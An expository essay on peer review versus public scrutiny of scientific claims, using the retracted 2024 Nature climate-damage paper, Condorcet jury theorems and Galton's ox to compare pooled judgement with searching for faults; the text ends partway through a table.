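# Crowd Judgement and Expert Review as Checks on Scientific Claims

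## Journal review, public scrutiny and two ways a crowd can help

In expert review, usually called peer review, a journal's editor chooses a few specialists to assess a research manuscript before the journal publishes it. In public scrutiny, anyone can check the work, specialist or not, usually in the open and after its release. Most published science has passed expert review. Public scrutiny has grown as releasing work online has become cheap, and researchers disagree about when it works better than expert review and how to measure that.

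One paper went through both journal review and public scrutiny. In April 2024 *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change", in which three researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany estimated how far a warming climate will cut incomes. Referees, typically two or three people at the Nature journals, had reviewed the paper and its data, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025). After release, readers opened it more than 300,000 times, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows withdrawn papers. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025), in *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*, then traced the most alarming numbers to Uzbekistan. The dataset showed the country's economy collapsing by 90% in 2000 and rebounding by 90% a decade later, according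 to The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*, and leaving Uzbekistan out cut the projected loss of world output by 2100 from 62% to 23%. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz withdrew their paper in December 2025 and thanked the critics by name in *Retraction Note* (2025).

Public scrutiny did better than journal review in this case, but the critique took almost sixteen months to appear. Faults that referees catch before publication also leave almost no public trace, so any collection of famous cases includes the referees' misses and few of their catches.

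### What a journal does with a manuscript

Springer Nature, which publishes the Nature journals, describes its review process in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*. An editor first judges whether the evidence supports the claims robustly enough, while support staff check ethics and conflicts of interest. Papers that fall short go no further, which academics call desk rejection. The editor sends the rest to two or three outside researchers, or more if the work spans several disciplines, chosen so that together they cover both the methods and the conclusions. Other journals usually use one to three referees, as Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) note in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*. Each referee writes a report, and the editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. A rejected author can try another journal, which normally ignores the earlier reports.

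Journal review mostly happens out of public view. *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* surveyed 322 editors in ecology, economics, medicine, physics and psychology. At 57% of the journals, referees knew who the authors were but authors did not know who the referees were, and at 36% neither side knew the other. Only 2% of editors encouraged referees to talk to one another, and 1% published the reports. About 8% thought it acceptable for an editor who disagreed with a referee's recommendation to alter the report without asking the referee. These percentages are rough, because only about a fifth of the invited editors answered and only 28 of those ran physics journals.

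Referees work mainly from the manuscript and often do not see the raw data. Most journals do not require authors to share it with anyone. In the same survey, 57% of editors said their journal encouraged data sharing without requiring it, and 12% said theirs required authors to post data to a trusted repository. Of the 210 editors who took a clear position, 95% would back a referee who asked for the raw data, though about one in six of those wanted a compelling reason first, and few would make acceptance depend on receiving the data.

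The trouble is that referees may not ask. In the interviews behind *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US*, most participants who had reviewed papers had never requested data or code, because the conferences did not demand it. One explained that a reviewer in this position reads the methods section and asks questions if it is unclear. That is a small group in one field, where conferences do much of the reviewing, and medicine may differ. But engineers elsewhere complain of the result. When Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2025), in *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, surveyed 452 professors in the USA and India, about 65% of the American engineers and 60% of the Indian ones named missing raw data as an obstacle to reproducing findings in their field. (Around one in twenty of the people they wrote to replied, and those with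 a grievance may have been likelier to.)

Checking data need not be very slow. *Let referees see the data* (2016), an editorial in Scientific Data, which publishes descriptions of datasets, reports that referees could evaluate data in good time. Those referees have an easier task than most, since they judge only whether they would trust the dataset enough to use it. And access to the data doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice problems. By the Potsdam Institute's own account, the Uzbek figures went through review along with everything else.

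### How recently this became normal

Henry Oldenburg, who founded the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in London in 1665, ran the journal more or less alone. Many scientists suppose that refereeing is as old as the scientific journal, and the usual story credits Oldenburg with it. The historian Melinda Baldwin (2020) rejects this story in *Peer Review*, tracing it to a 1971 paper by two sociologists who had misunderstood or misdated some of Oldenburg's letters.

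Refereeing in something like the modern sense began in 1831 with a plan for open reports. William Whewell, an English polymath, proposed that two Fellows of the Royal Society write a joint, signed report on each submission, which the Society would print. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock took the first paper, disagreed vehemently about it, and struggled to draft anything both would sign. The Society kept using written reports but made them confidential. For decades a referee's task was to warn the editor of anything that might embarrass the Society, not necessarily to judge whether the findings were true. The idea of the referee as a gatekeeper, responsible for the quality of the literature as a whole, came later in the century, when scientists began to complain of too many bad papers.

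Even then, many good journals did not use referees. *Nature* relied on its own staff well into the twentieth century. In 1936 Albert Einstein received a referee's comments from the American journal *Physical Review*. He replied that he had not authorised the editor to show the manuscript to specialists, and took the paper elsewhere. Refereeing stayed optional until after the Second World War, when the volume of papers grew rapidly and editors needed help. *Physical Review* went from 2,310 pages in 1940 to 24,544 in 1969, as Baldwin wrote in *Time*.

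Workload explains why journals used more referees, but not why refereeing came to stand for scientific legitimacy, which Baldwin attributes to a fight over research funding. In the mid-1970s three members of the US Congress attacked National Science Foundation grants as frivolous, and one of them called the foundation's review process a sham. At hearings in July 1975 scientists answered that review by colleagues was indispensable to science. The term "peer review" spread in the same years, along with the idea that only an author's peers may judge the work. Other countries followed, some reluctantly. In 1989 the editors of *The Lancet* still insisted that "reviewers are advisers not decision makers", but by the 1990s few journals held out. *In Referees We Trust?* (Baldwin, 2026) gives this history at book length.

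Refereeing gained its authority in an argument about who should control research funds, before anyone had tested how many errors referees catch, but this history does not show that it works badly.

### How the public checks a claim

Public scrutiny takes several forms. Mathematicians and physicists post preprints, manuscripts that no journal has yet reviewed, and debate one another's preprints on blogs and in new ones. On comment sites such as PubPeer, readers, often using pseudonyms, criticise papers that journals have already published. Forecasters estimate whether a finding will recur when someone repeats the study on new data. They do this in surveys or in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. On the social network X, volunteers in the Community Notes programme write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. Independent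 researchers also rerun analyses using the original data, as Bearpark and colleagues did.

Public scrutiny can take on more papers at once than any journal could handle. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 preprints reporting progress by one of its AI models on 372 mathematics problems, and within 24 hours it had withdrawn three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). No editor could have found referees for 722 papers in that time. The three withdrawals reflect only the errors found quickly, though, and are little evidence of how closely anyone had read the other 719.

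### Pooling and search

A crowd can help in two ways that people often confuse. Pooling means combining many judgements into one, by vote, average or market price. Six friends guess how long a drive will take, some too high and some too low, and the average is closer than most of their guesses, provided they have not all forgotten the same roadworks. Search means exposing a claim to many readers so that at least one of them finds a fault that the others can then confirm. When ten people look for a dropped contact lens, one of them can find it and show the others, so they don't need to vote on where it is.

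Pooling and search succeed under very different conditions. Pooling needs judges who are right on average and who do not all err in the same direction. Arvan and colleagues, who want to replace journal referees with open review by many readers, start from the premise that researchers do better than chance at recognising good papers. If that were false, they argue, journals might as well publish at random. Jury theorems, mathematical results about when a larger group votes more accurately, make the condition exact. Search needs only one able reader and a fault that others can verify.

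Suppose, for illustration, that each reader independently has a 1% chance of noticing a particular fault. With *n* readers, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 2% for two readers and 95% for three hundred. If those three hundred readers vote on whether the paper is sound, about 297 of them will clear it, so the vote will almost certainly be wrong even though at least one reader has probably noticed the fault.

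Referees, though, read more carefully than people who skim an abstract. If each of two referees has a 30% chance of catching the fault, together they catch it 51% of the time. It would take about seventy casual readers, each with a 1% chance, to match them. Audience size is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly a paper is checked, which depends on how many people read closely enough to have a real chance of finding the fault.

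More readers also make more mistakes. If one reader in a hundred raises a wrong complaint, three hundred readers raise about three, and somebody has to sort them from the correct one. Search is therefore most useful where checking a complaint takes much less work than finding it.

The climate paper drew one complaint that was easy to check and one that was hard. The team had put *Data and code for "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2024) online, and it had reached a third version by eight days after publication, so anyone could remove Uzbekistan, rerun the analysis and see the estimate change. The team accepted the point and found that the figures for 1995 to 1999 had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, made the other complaint, arguing that neighbouring regions'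 economies move together and that the paper had therefore understated its uncertainty. The team responded by allowing for correlation between places up to 500 kilometres apart. Schötz told Retraction Watch that this still ignored strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The team answered that correlation faded with distance, a disagreement that removing data and rerunning the analysis cannot settle.

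Everyone agreed that the Uzbek data were wrong, and readers could easily confirm it, but they still had to judge what the right estimate was. Leaving Uzbekistan out reduced the estimated mid-century loss from 19% to 6%, while the authors' corrected data and adjusted model gave 17%.

### What "better" could mean

Whether a crowd beats a pair of referees depends on the job. Hiring committees and busy readers mostly want papers sorted by quality. Arvan and colleagues compare the two systems only on this job, leaving out, for example, whether review improves the papers. Someone who plans to build on a result cares more about whether anyone has caught its errors. A doctor or an official wants to know whether the finding would recur in a replication, meaning a fresh test of the same question on new data. That is a forecast, which later studies can score. A reviewer or crowd may be good at one of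 these jobs and bad at another, since a well-argued paper on an important question may still rest on a bad spreadsheet.

Both kinds of checking take time. Researchers spend an estimated 68.5 million hours a year on reviewing, according to a figure from the reviewing platform Publons cited in *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review*. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright (2021) count those hours as lost research time. They also count delay as a loss, because other scientists cannot build on a manuscript while it waits and may waste time duplicating it. Public critics spend hours too, but these are harder to add up. Where the public is the only check, errors circulate while the checking goes on. Other papers had cited the climate study 168 times by the day it was retracted.

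Public scrutiny can also produce false accusations. A referee who wrongly condemns a paper in a confidential report delays the author by some months, but a false public charge becomes associated with the author's name. Under Retraction Watch's article on the climate paper, some commenters declared that the authors had lied or made the mistake on purpose, though the published record points to a currency conversion as the cause. The same open process also produced a careful critique by Bearpark and colleagues.

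A method can do better on one of these counts and worse on another, and then the verdict depends on how much weight each deserves. Heesen and Bright try to avoid the weighing. They consider the likely effects of abolishing review before publication one at a time, and conclude that abolition does as well or better wherever the evidence is good enough to judge. If that held on every count, the weights would not matter, but they concede that the evidence on some counts is too weak to judge. These include the assurance that review gives outsiders and the chance it gives unknown authors to be read. If either turned out to favour journals, the weights would matter.

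### Few and chosen, many and self-selected

Many crowds consist of experts, so "crowd against experts" is a misleading name. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang held posts at Princeton, Columbia and Stanford. Schötz also worked at the Potsdam Institute, which employed the paper's authors. *Nature* could have asked any of them to referee the paper. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) treats the episode as the publication process working as it should, with specialists in the field prompting the correction. Similarly, when Garrett Lisi, who had left academia after a doctorate in physics, posted a supposed theory of everything in 2007, a consensus against it formed on the major physics blogs and in follow-up preprints.

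Journal review relies on a few readers chosen by an editor, while public scrutiny relies on a larger number of volunteers. An editor can make sure that someone competent checks the statistics and that even a dull paper gets read. Volunteers read what interests them. The climate study drew critics partly because its estimate for 2100 was about three times as large as earlier ones, and a paper with the same bad data and an unremarkable answer might never have been examined. Arvan and colleagues, who favour the open system, admit that there is only anecdotal evidence that researchers habitually read and publicly evaluate new preprints, even in mathematics and physics, where posting them is standard. They also admit that no formal study has measured how widely researchers discuss preprints before a journal gets involved.

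## Jury theorems and the argument for open review

Nobody has measured how well open review sorts papers, so Arvan and colleagues use a mathematical argument for it. They take a theorem about majority votes that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 and adapt it to reviewers.

### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group voting yes or no on a question such as whether a paper is sound. It assumes that the question has a correct answer, that every voter has the same chance *p* of getting it right, with *p* above one half, and that the votes are independent, so one voter's error gives no information about another's. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows (two voters at a time, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

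If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, because any of the three may be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. A majority of 11 such voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. In a large group, the share of correct votes is usually close to 60% and rarely falls below half.

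By the same arithmetic, if voters are usually wrong, a majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, a majority of 11 about 25% and a majority of 101 about 2%. A single voter is more reliable than any of these majorities, but less reliable than a coin toss.

When voters are only slightly better than chance, a majority vote needs a very large crowd to be reliable. Arvan and colleagues calculate that if voters are right 51% of the time, a jury of 100 reaches the wrong verdict about 38% of the time and ties another 8%, while a jury of 100,000 is wrong about once in ten billion verdicts. They admit that these numbers are wildly unrealistic for peer review, where the likely comparison is closer to five reviews against three. If reviewers are right 60% of the time, going from three reviews to five raises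 the majority's accuracy from 65% to 68%.

Majority rule is also not always the best way to combine votes. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that it makes the fewest errors when the voters are equally competent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. The second condition fails at a selective journal, where most submissions don't deserve acceptance. If one submission in ten deserves acceptance and each voter is right 60% of the time, every yes vote multiplies the odds that the paper is good by 1.5, and every no vote divides them by 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 9, so yes votes have to outnumber no votes by six before the paper is more likely good than not. If three referees all vote yes, the chance that the paper is good is still only 27%.

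Real groups also mix stronger and weaker judges, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats as the main threat to the idea that a bigger group is more reliable. Three referees who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. Adding two readers who are each right 55% of the time lowers that to 75%, even though both do better than chance. Fifteen readers who are each right 60% of the time would do about as well as the three referees.

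### When judges err together

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to meet, and its failure is easiest to see with scores. Let each reviewer's score be the paper's true quality plus an error. The errors have variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread, and any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The variance of the sum of *n* errors contains *n* terms of size σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair of reviewers. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average score:

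σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

As the number of reviewers grows, this shrinks towards ρσ², so it approaches 0 only when ρ is 0, in which case it equals σ²/*n*.

| Reviewers | Variance of the average, ρ = 0 | Variance of the average, ρ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50σ² | 0.65σ² |
| 3 | 0.33σ² | 0.53σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.37σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.31σ² |

A hundred readers whose errors correlate at 0.3 are barely more accurate on average than three independent referees. If the referees' errors also correlate at 0.3, the hundred readers are much more accurate, with a variance in their average error of 0.31σ² against the referees' 0.53σ². The comparison therefore depends on whether volunteers' errors are more correlated than those of chosen referees, and Arvan and colleagues know of no study that has measured this for open review.

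A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their votes still correlate if they rely on the same evidence, methods or concepts. For example, everyone who took the climate paper's dataset as given started from the same wrong figures for Uzbekistan. Referees can also share errors. The Transmitter's *Lack of reviewers threatens robustness of neuroscience literature* warns that a small group of scientists with a shared misconception can bias peer review significantly.

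Theorists have tried to repair the theorem by requiring only that votes be independent given the voters' shared circumstances. That is much more plausible, but some circumstances are misleading and most people then get the answer wrong, which undermines the assumption that voters are competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version that allows for such cases. On competence, they assume only that voters are good judges at least as often as they are equally bad ones. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but their reliability cannot exceed the share of cases in which the evidence favours the right answer, plus half the share in which it favours neither answer.

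The ceiling on a crowd's accuracy can be low. Suppose four manuscripts in five give a fair picture of the research, and each reader judges those correctly 70% of the time. The fifth misleads, perhaps because someone made up the data, and each reader judges it correctly only 30% of the time. Overall, a reader is right 62% of the time, and at that rate Condorcet's formula gives a majority of 101 readers a more than 99% chance of being right. The majority would actually be right 80% of the time, since it would almost always misjudge the misleading fifth. Adding readers could not change that, but raw data or a new experiment might.

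### The argument of Arvan, Bright and Heesen

The argument for open review assumes that researchers recognise good papers better than chance, that they share a rough standard of quality, and that they would write more reviews per paper in the open than journals collect. Arvan and colleagues defend the first two assumptions by pointing out that journals already depend on them. If researchers had no common standard, one reviewer's approval would give nobody else a reason to read the paper. A defender of journals who rejects either assumption therefore gives up the case for journals too.

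This is a strong reply to someone who thinks nobody can judge papers, but a weaker one to someone who thinks that editors choose people who can and that volunteers are worse. Arvan and colleagues accept that clear evidence that chosen referees are better would defeat their main argument, but they say that none exists and that studies of referees are discouraging. Referees at one leading medical journal agreed about what to do with a manuscript barely more often than chance would predict. Arvan and colleagues also suspect that chosen specialists share biases, because established researchers have views to protect and people in one small field tend to think alike.

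However, the evidence of low agreement casts doubt on their premise. Two referees who err independently and are each right 60% of the time give the same yes-or-no verdict only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so agreement near chance suggests that referees are right not much more than half the time. In their own example, a jury of 100 whose members are each right 51% of the time reaches the right verdict only about 54% of the time.

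If referees turned out to be better, Arvan and colleagues would keep their reviews and weight every score by the reviewer's competence. Suppose three referees' scores each have variance σ² and ten volunteers' scores each have variance 9σ². A plain average of all thirteen has variance 0.55σ², worse than the 0.33σ² of the referees alone. Weighting each score in inverse proportion to its variance lowers this to 0.24σ². With ideal weights and independent errors, an extra reviewer always helps a little. But choosing the weights requires knowing how good each reviewer is, which is hard to find out when reviewers scarcely agree.

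### Theorems for scores and for reasons

Reviewers usually give more than a yes-or-no verdict, so Arvan and colleagues prove two further theorems. Their theorem for scores assumes that each reviewer's score has an expected value equal to the paper's quality and that reviewers' errors are independent. If each score has variance σ², the average of *n* scores has variance σ²/*n*, and the chance of ranking two papers in the wrong order falls as the number of reviewers grows.

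To put numbers on it, let two papers differ in quality by half the standard deviation of individual scores, with errors that follow a bell curve. Three independent reviewers for each paper put the better one first about 73% of the time, ten do so 87% of the time and a hundred almost always. If errors about the same paper correlate at 0.3, a hundred reviewers manage 74%. (Some people object that scores can only rank papers, so that averaging them is meaningless. Arvan and colleagues offer the median to anyone worried about that.)

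Quality in this theorem is the average score that the whole pool of reviewers would give. A bigger sample therefore comes closer to the community's opinion, but the theorem does not show whether that opinion is sound.

Their theorem for reasons describes a paper by its scores on many features, such as how far its authors generalise from their results. Each combination of scores is a point on a landscape whose height is quality. Each feature has an ideal level, and both too much and too little count against the paper. A reviewer who has particular tastes or misreads some features sees the landscape shifted to one side. If the shifts are independent and average out to zero, the centre of mass of the reviewers' averaged landscape tends to move closer to the true centre as more reviewers join.

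Arvan and colleagues call the centre of mass a fairly crude measure of similarity, and a small example shows its limits. Suppose quality is 10 at the ideal point and falls by 2 for every step away from it in either direction. Half of the reviewers see the landscape shifted one step to the left, and the other half see it shifted one step to the right. Everyone gives the ideal paper an 8. A paper one step from the ideal, whose true quality is 8, gets 10 from half of the reviewers and 6 from the rest, so it also averages 8. The average shift is zero, as the theorem requires, but the crowd cannot distinguish the best paper from a slightly worse one, however many reviewers join. Papers further from the ideal are still ranked correctly, so a crowd like this could weed out poor work but fail to identify the best.

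### Whether reviewers share a standard

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) took ten criteria from thirteen sets of reviewer guidelines, mostly from computer science venues, and assessed how far anyone could check each one at the time of review. They rated only completeness of reporting as relatively reliable. They judged technical soundness and four other criteria partly checkable, and found no dependable answer for novelty, significance, fit with the venue or clarity. They conclude that collecting more opinions has limited value, and would instead require an independent check of any judgement that is about to decide a paper's outcome.

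Arvan and colleagues use a standard specific to a paper's topic and purpose, and they allow lasting disagreement among reviewers on particular points. That may be enough for judging whether a paper is a competent study of its question, but it seems less likely to be enough for judging whether it will matter in ten years, which is much of what selective journals try to judge.

Debernardi, in *Peer review as a measurement tool*, accepts the idea of a shared standard but doubts that individual biases cancel out. Some reviewers mark harshly, some favour certain topics or methods, and some have a quarrel with the author. Debernardi models a score as the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's general severity and the reviewer's bias towards that paper. Severity is easier to correct, since a harsh reviewer will be harsh about many papers. Debernardi has no convincing way to measure the bias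 towards a particular paper, and reviewers who choose what to review will tend to choose papers they have feelings about. Debernardi still wants someone to try open scoring, because journals decide on two or three reviews, and no empirical researcher would trust a conclusion based on two or three data points.

### Who reviews the obscure papers

Open review could give each paper more reviews without anyone working longer. A paper that goes to three journals, with two referees at each, collects six reports, but each editor sees only two. If the referees posted their reports in public, all six could be used to judge the paper. Revisions complicate this, since a complaint about the first draft may not apply to the third. Arvan and colleagues think old reviews stay useful when the changes are small, and they suggest emailing reviewers to ask whether their reviews still apply.

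The argument for open review relies on the average number of reviews per paper, but attention is uneven. Suppose journals get three reviews for each of a hundred papers, from reviewers who are each right 60% of the time. The majority will be right on about 65% of the papers. An open system collects five hundred reviews from equally accurate reviewers, an average of five per paper, but ten popular papers get 41 each and the other ninety get one each. The majority is then right about 90% of the time on the popular papers and 60% of the time on the rest, or 63% overall. The average number of reviews has risen by two thirds, but slightly fewer papers are judged correctly. If the five hundred reviews were spread evenly, 68% would be judged correctly.

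Debernardi notes that sites for discussing papers in public already exist, but researchers do not habitually use them. Arvan and colleagues reply that refereeing for journals also rests on little more than social pressure, and that a similar norm could develop around open review, perhaps helped by public recognition for top reviewers like that given by the film site Rotten Tomatoes. That is plausible, but at present journals have an advantage with dull papers, because an editor can keep asking until someone agrees to review them.

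A lack of comments on a paper is also hard to interpret. *Peer-to-Peer Review and Its Aporias* distinguishes cases where readers found no problems, cases where they found problems too fundamental to raise in public, and cases where nobody read the paper. Acceptance by a journal at least implies that somebody looked at the paper.

Heesen and Bright suggest giving someone a role like today's editor, soliciting reviews for newly posted papers so that each has a minimum number of readers. This would greatly reduce the unevenness in the attention papers receive. It would also bring back the person who picks the reviewers, although this person could not stop publication.

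### Influence and manipulation

In open review, later reviewers can read what earlier ones wrote, so one prominent opinion may start a cascade. Arvan and colleagues reply, following the philosopher David Estlund, that reviewers can defer a good deal to an influential voice and still be independent in the sense the theorem needs, as long as each adds some insight of their own that tracks the truth. They also note that prediction markets have tended to forecast replications at least as well as private surveys, even though traders see one another's opinions through the price. But reviewers, unlike traders, usually have no money at stake and don't find out whether they were right. Experiments on social influence test the worry about cascades more directly.

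Their other answer is that academics enjoy disagreeing. When John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice*, critics attacked it from several sides, others defended it, and a rough consensus emerged that the book was important and flawed in particular ways. Such debate gives each participant more information, but it also leaves them relying on more of the same sources, which is how errors become correlated.

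Organised manipulation would do more damage, since a mob out to punish an author is neither competent nor independent. Arvan and colleagues would still let anyone review anything. For each small subfield, researchers would endorse one another's expertise until between twenty and a hundred people counted as experts. The site would show the experts' average score beside the average from everyone. A wide gap could mean that a mob had arrived, or that outsiders had noticed an error the specialists had talked themselves into accepting. Either way, readers would know to look at the paper themselves.

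They would also publish the median, because hostile reviewers who supply fewer than half of the scores cannot move it outside the range of the genuine ones. If forty genuine reviewers average 7 out of 10 and twenty hostile ones give 1, the average falls to 5, while the median falls only to about the lower quartile of the genuine scores. The site could also flag a burst of reviews from first-time reviewers. These are sensible defences against crude attacks, but they do less against a large research programme whose members sincerely mark down a rival, because those members are experts and appear in both averages.

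### Work that the incumbents dislike

Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, bases a counterexample on that kind of sincere hostility. In the model, incumbent researchers favour work that fits with their own, so the chance that a truly revolutionary idea gets published tends to zero as the jury grows.

Condorcet's arithmetic illustrates how this happens. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of approving a revolutionary paper that deserves approval, a panel of three approves it 35% of the time and a crowd of 101 about 2% of the time. Small panels are erratic, which gives an unorthodox paper a chance. Resubmission improves its chances further. An author who submits to three journals in turn, each with a fresh panel of three, has a 73% chance that at least one approves the paper. A bad paper that each referee approves 40% of the time has the same 73% chance. The randomness that lets through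 a few revolutionary ideas therefore also lets in a good deal of poor work. Muller's point is strongest for someone who cares far more about missing those ideas than about admitting poor work.

Incumbents can bias small panels too. *Peer-review in a world with rational scientists* (2010) models a system in which some referees avoid accepting work better than their own. It finds that journal review selects for quality no better than chance unless the fractions of these referees and of unreliable ones stay well below 30%. Arvan and colleagues would add that editors tend to pick established specialists, who have the most to lose from a scientific revolution. Under open review, the paper is already public when the scores come in, so a hostile majority can rank it low but can't block its publication. This may make little difference to the author if everyone reads from the top of the ranking.

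Muller also complains that Arvan and colleagues never establish what is wrong with journal review, and that they appeal to the value of diversity without representing it in their formal model. The complaint about diversity is largely fair for the theorems, where reviewers differ only by random error, but less fair to the wider argument, which rests partly on evidence of conservative bias among referees.

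### Abolishing review before publication

Heesen and Bright propose changing when review happens as well as who does it. Authors would publish their own work online when they think it is ready, and post new versions as comments arrive. Journals would remain as curators, reviewing and choosing among papers that are already public.

They list several gains besides the time saved and the end of delay. Publishing would cost less. They cite an estimate of about £4,000 to publish and distribute a journal article, against about $10 to host a paper on the preprint server arXiv. Women, who have reason to expect harsher treatment from referees, would no longer have to write for a few gatekeepers. Hiring committees would rely less on where a paper appeared, which reflects the guess of an editor and up to three referees, and more on how other researchers used it.

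They also argue that little would be lost if journals disappeared. Papers in high-ranking journals exaggerate effects more and are retracted more often than papers in lower-ranking ones, and they do not appear to be methodologically sounder. Referees seldom catch fraud because, in the words of a criminologist they quote, "reading a paper is neither a replication nor a lie-detecting device". A determined author can get almost anything published somewhere, so passing review is weak evidence of a paper's quality.

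As Heesen and Bright expect, the case for open review looks weaker when it comes to who gets attention. Well-known authors might take an even larger share if anonymous referees no longer gave unknown ones a way in. In a public essay, Bright and Heesen describe the same process among writers and pundits, where those with the most followers gain new ones most easily. *Peer-to-Peer Review and Its Aporias*, which is otherwise sympathetic to open review, credits anonymous refereeing with helping women and people of colour enter scholarly conversations. Heesen and Bright answer that journal reviewers already favour prestigious authors, and that nobody knows whether fame matters more before publication or after.

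Rowbottom (2022), in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, replies that their comparison leaves out the burden of making the change, the biases that review before publication avoids, and the harm from publishing more papers. The burden of the change is the easiest to accept, because scientists would bear it once and the benefits, if real, would continue. Bias is harder to dismiss. For example, a reviewer who reads a paper after a month of public comment can follow the crowd, which a referee cannot do if no one else has discussed the manuscript yet.

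The jury-theorem argument for open review assumes that each paper would get more reviews. That premise would be doubtful if the number of papers rose by half and researchers spent the same hours reviewing, because each paper would then get a third fewer reviews. Heesen and Bright can reply that most of the extra papers would have found a journal eventually, after using up several sets of referees. Neither side has the figures to show how much the number of papers would grow.

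### The mathematics of search

Everything so far concerns pooling. In search, if each of *n* readers independently notices a fault with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If two referees each have a 0.3 probability of noticing the fault, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them will. If each reader's probability is only 0.01, the chance is 87% with two hundred readers but only 18% with twenty. An obscure preprint with twenty casual readers is therefore much less well checked than one with two careful referees.

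Weak readers do less harm in a search for faults than in a vote, where they can tip the majority the wrong way, because a reader who misses a fault doesn't undo what others have found. Shared blind spots still limit the search. If 30% of faults can't be seen in the manuscript because they lie in data the authors withheld, no number of readers will find more than 70% of them.

The formula also applies to mistaken complaints. If each reader has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, two hundred readers will raise at least one against 87% of sound papers. A journal that rejected every paper with a complaint would therefore lose most of its sound ones. People who screen studies for literature reviews face a smaller version of this problem. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) notes that when two AI models screen papers, keeping every paper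 that either model selects catches more relevant papers but also lets in more irrelevant ones.

The work of sorting the complaints depends on how long each one takes to check. Suppose a thousand papers, a hundred of them faulty, have two hundred readers each. If each reader has a 1% chance of noticing a fault and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, they will make about 200 correct complaints and 2,000 mistaken ones, and will find 87 of the hundred faults. If each complaint takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 370 hours, or roughly four hours per faulty paper found. If each takes two working days, the total is about 35,000 hours, or 400 per faulty paper found, and it would probably be cheaper to hire more referees.

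Some complaints are much easier to check than others. Anyone with the dataset can recompute a wrong total in minutes, but experts can take years to agree on whether a long proof has a gap. In the dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's 500-page argument for the abc conjecture in number theory, readers who reported a flaw then had to persuade everyone else that it was one.

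## Experiments on how groups judge facts

Jury theorems show how well a crowd would do if its members' errors were independent. Researchers test real crowds by asking many people a question with a known answer, such as a weight or the number of sweets in a jar, and comparing the combined guess with the truth. The most famous result comes from a cattle show.

### Galton's ox

At a livestock show in Plymouth, people paid sixpence each to compete for prizes by guessing what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The English statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, threw out thirteen that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. As he explained in *Vox Populi* (1907), he used the median, the middle guess when all are ranked, because a majority would reject any other figure as too low or too high. He reported a median of 1,207 pounds and an actual weight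 of 1,198, so the median was 9 pounds, or 0.8%, too high.

Galton's published figures for the ox's weight and the median guess were both slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets at University College London and found that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the median guess was 1,208, which is 11 pounds too high. Galton's draft had the right median and the wrong weight, and he apparently changed the median instead of the weight when tidying up the sums. The mean, which Galton published only after a reader of *Nature* asked about it, was 1,197 pounds, the same as the ox's weight.

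The mean guess needed only a little luck to match the true weight exactly. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so the mean of 787 independent guesses would usually fall within four or five pounds of the crowd's centre. It is more surprising that the crowd was centred on the true weight, even though half of its members guessed below 1,162 pounds or above 1,236.

### What the spread of guesses does

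A piece of algebra shows how an average can be so much better than the guesses that go into it. Call the truth θ, the guesses *x*ᵢ and their average x̄. Each person's error splits into two parts, the distance from the person's guess to the average and the distance from the average to the truth:

*x*ᵢ − θ = (*x*ᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − θ)

Squaring both sides gives (*x*ᵢ − x̄)² + (x̄ − θ)² + 2(*x*ᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − θ). When we average this over everyone, the last term disappears, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives:

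squared error of the average = average squared individual error − spread of the guesses

The spread here is the variance of the guesses, the average of (*x*ᵢ − x̄)². Scott Page, an American social scientist, named this result the diversity prediction theorem.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their average is 105. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. Their squared distances from 105 are 625, 25 and 400, which average 350. The squared error of the average is 375 − 350 = 25, which matches its error of 5. The table shows two variations on the same group.

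| Guesses (truth = 100) | Average | Average squared individual error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
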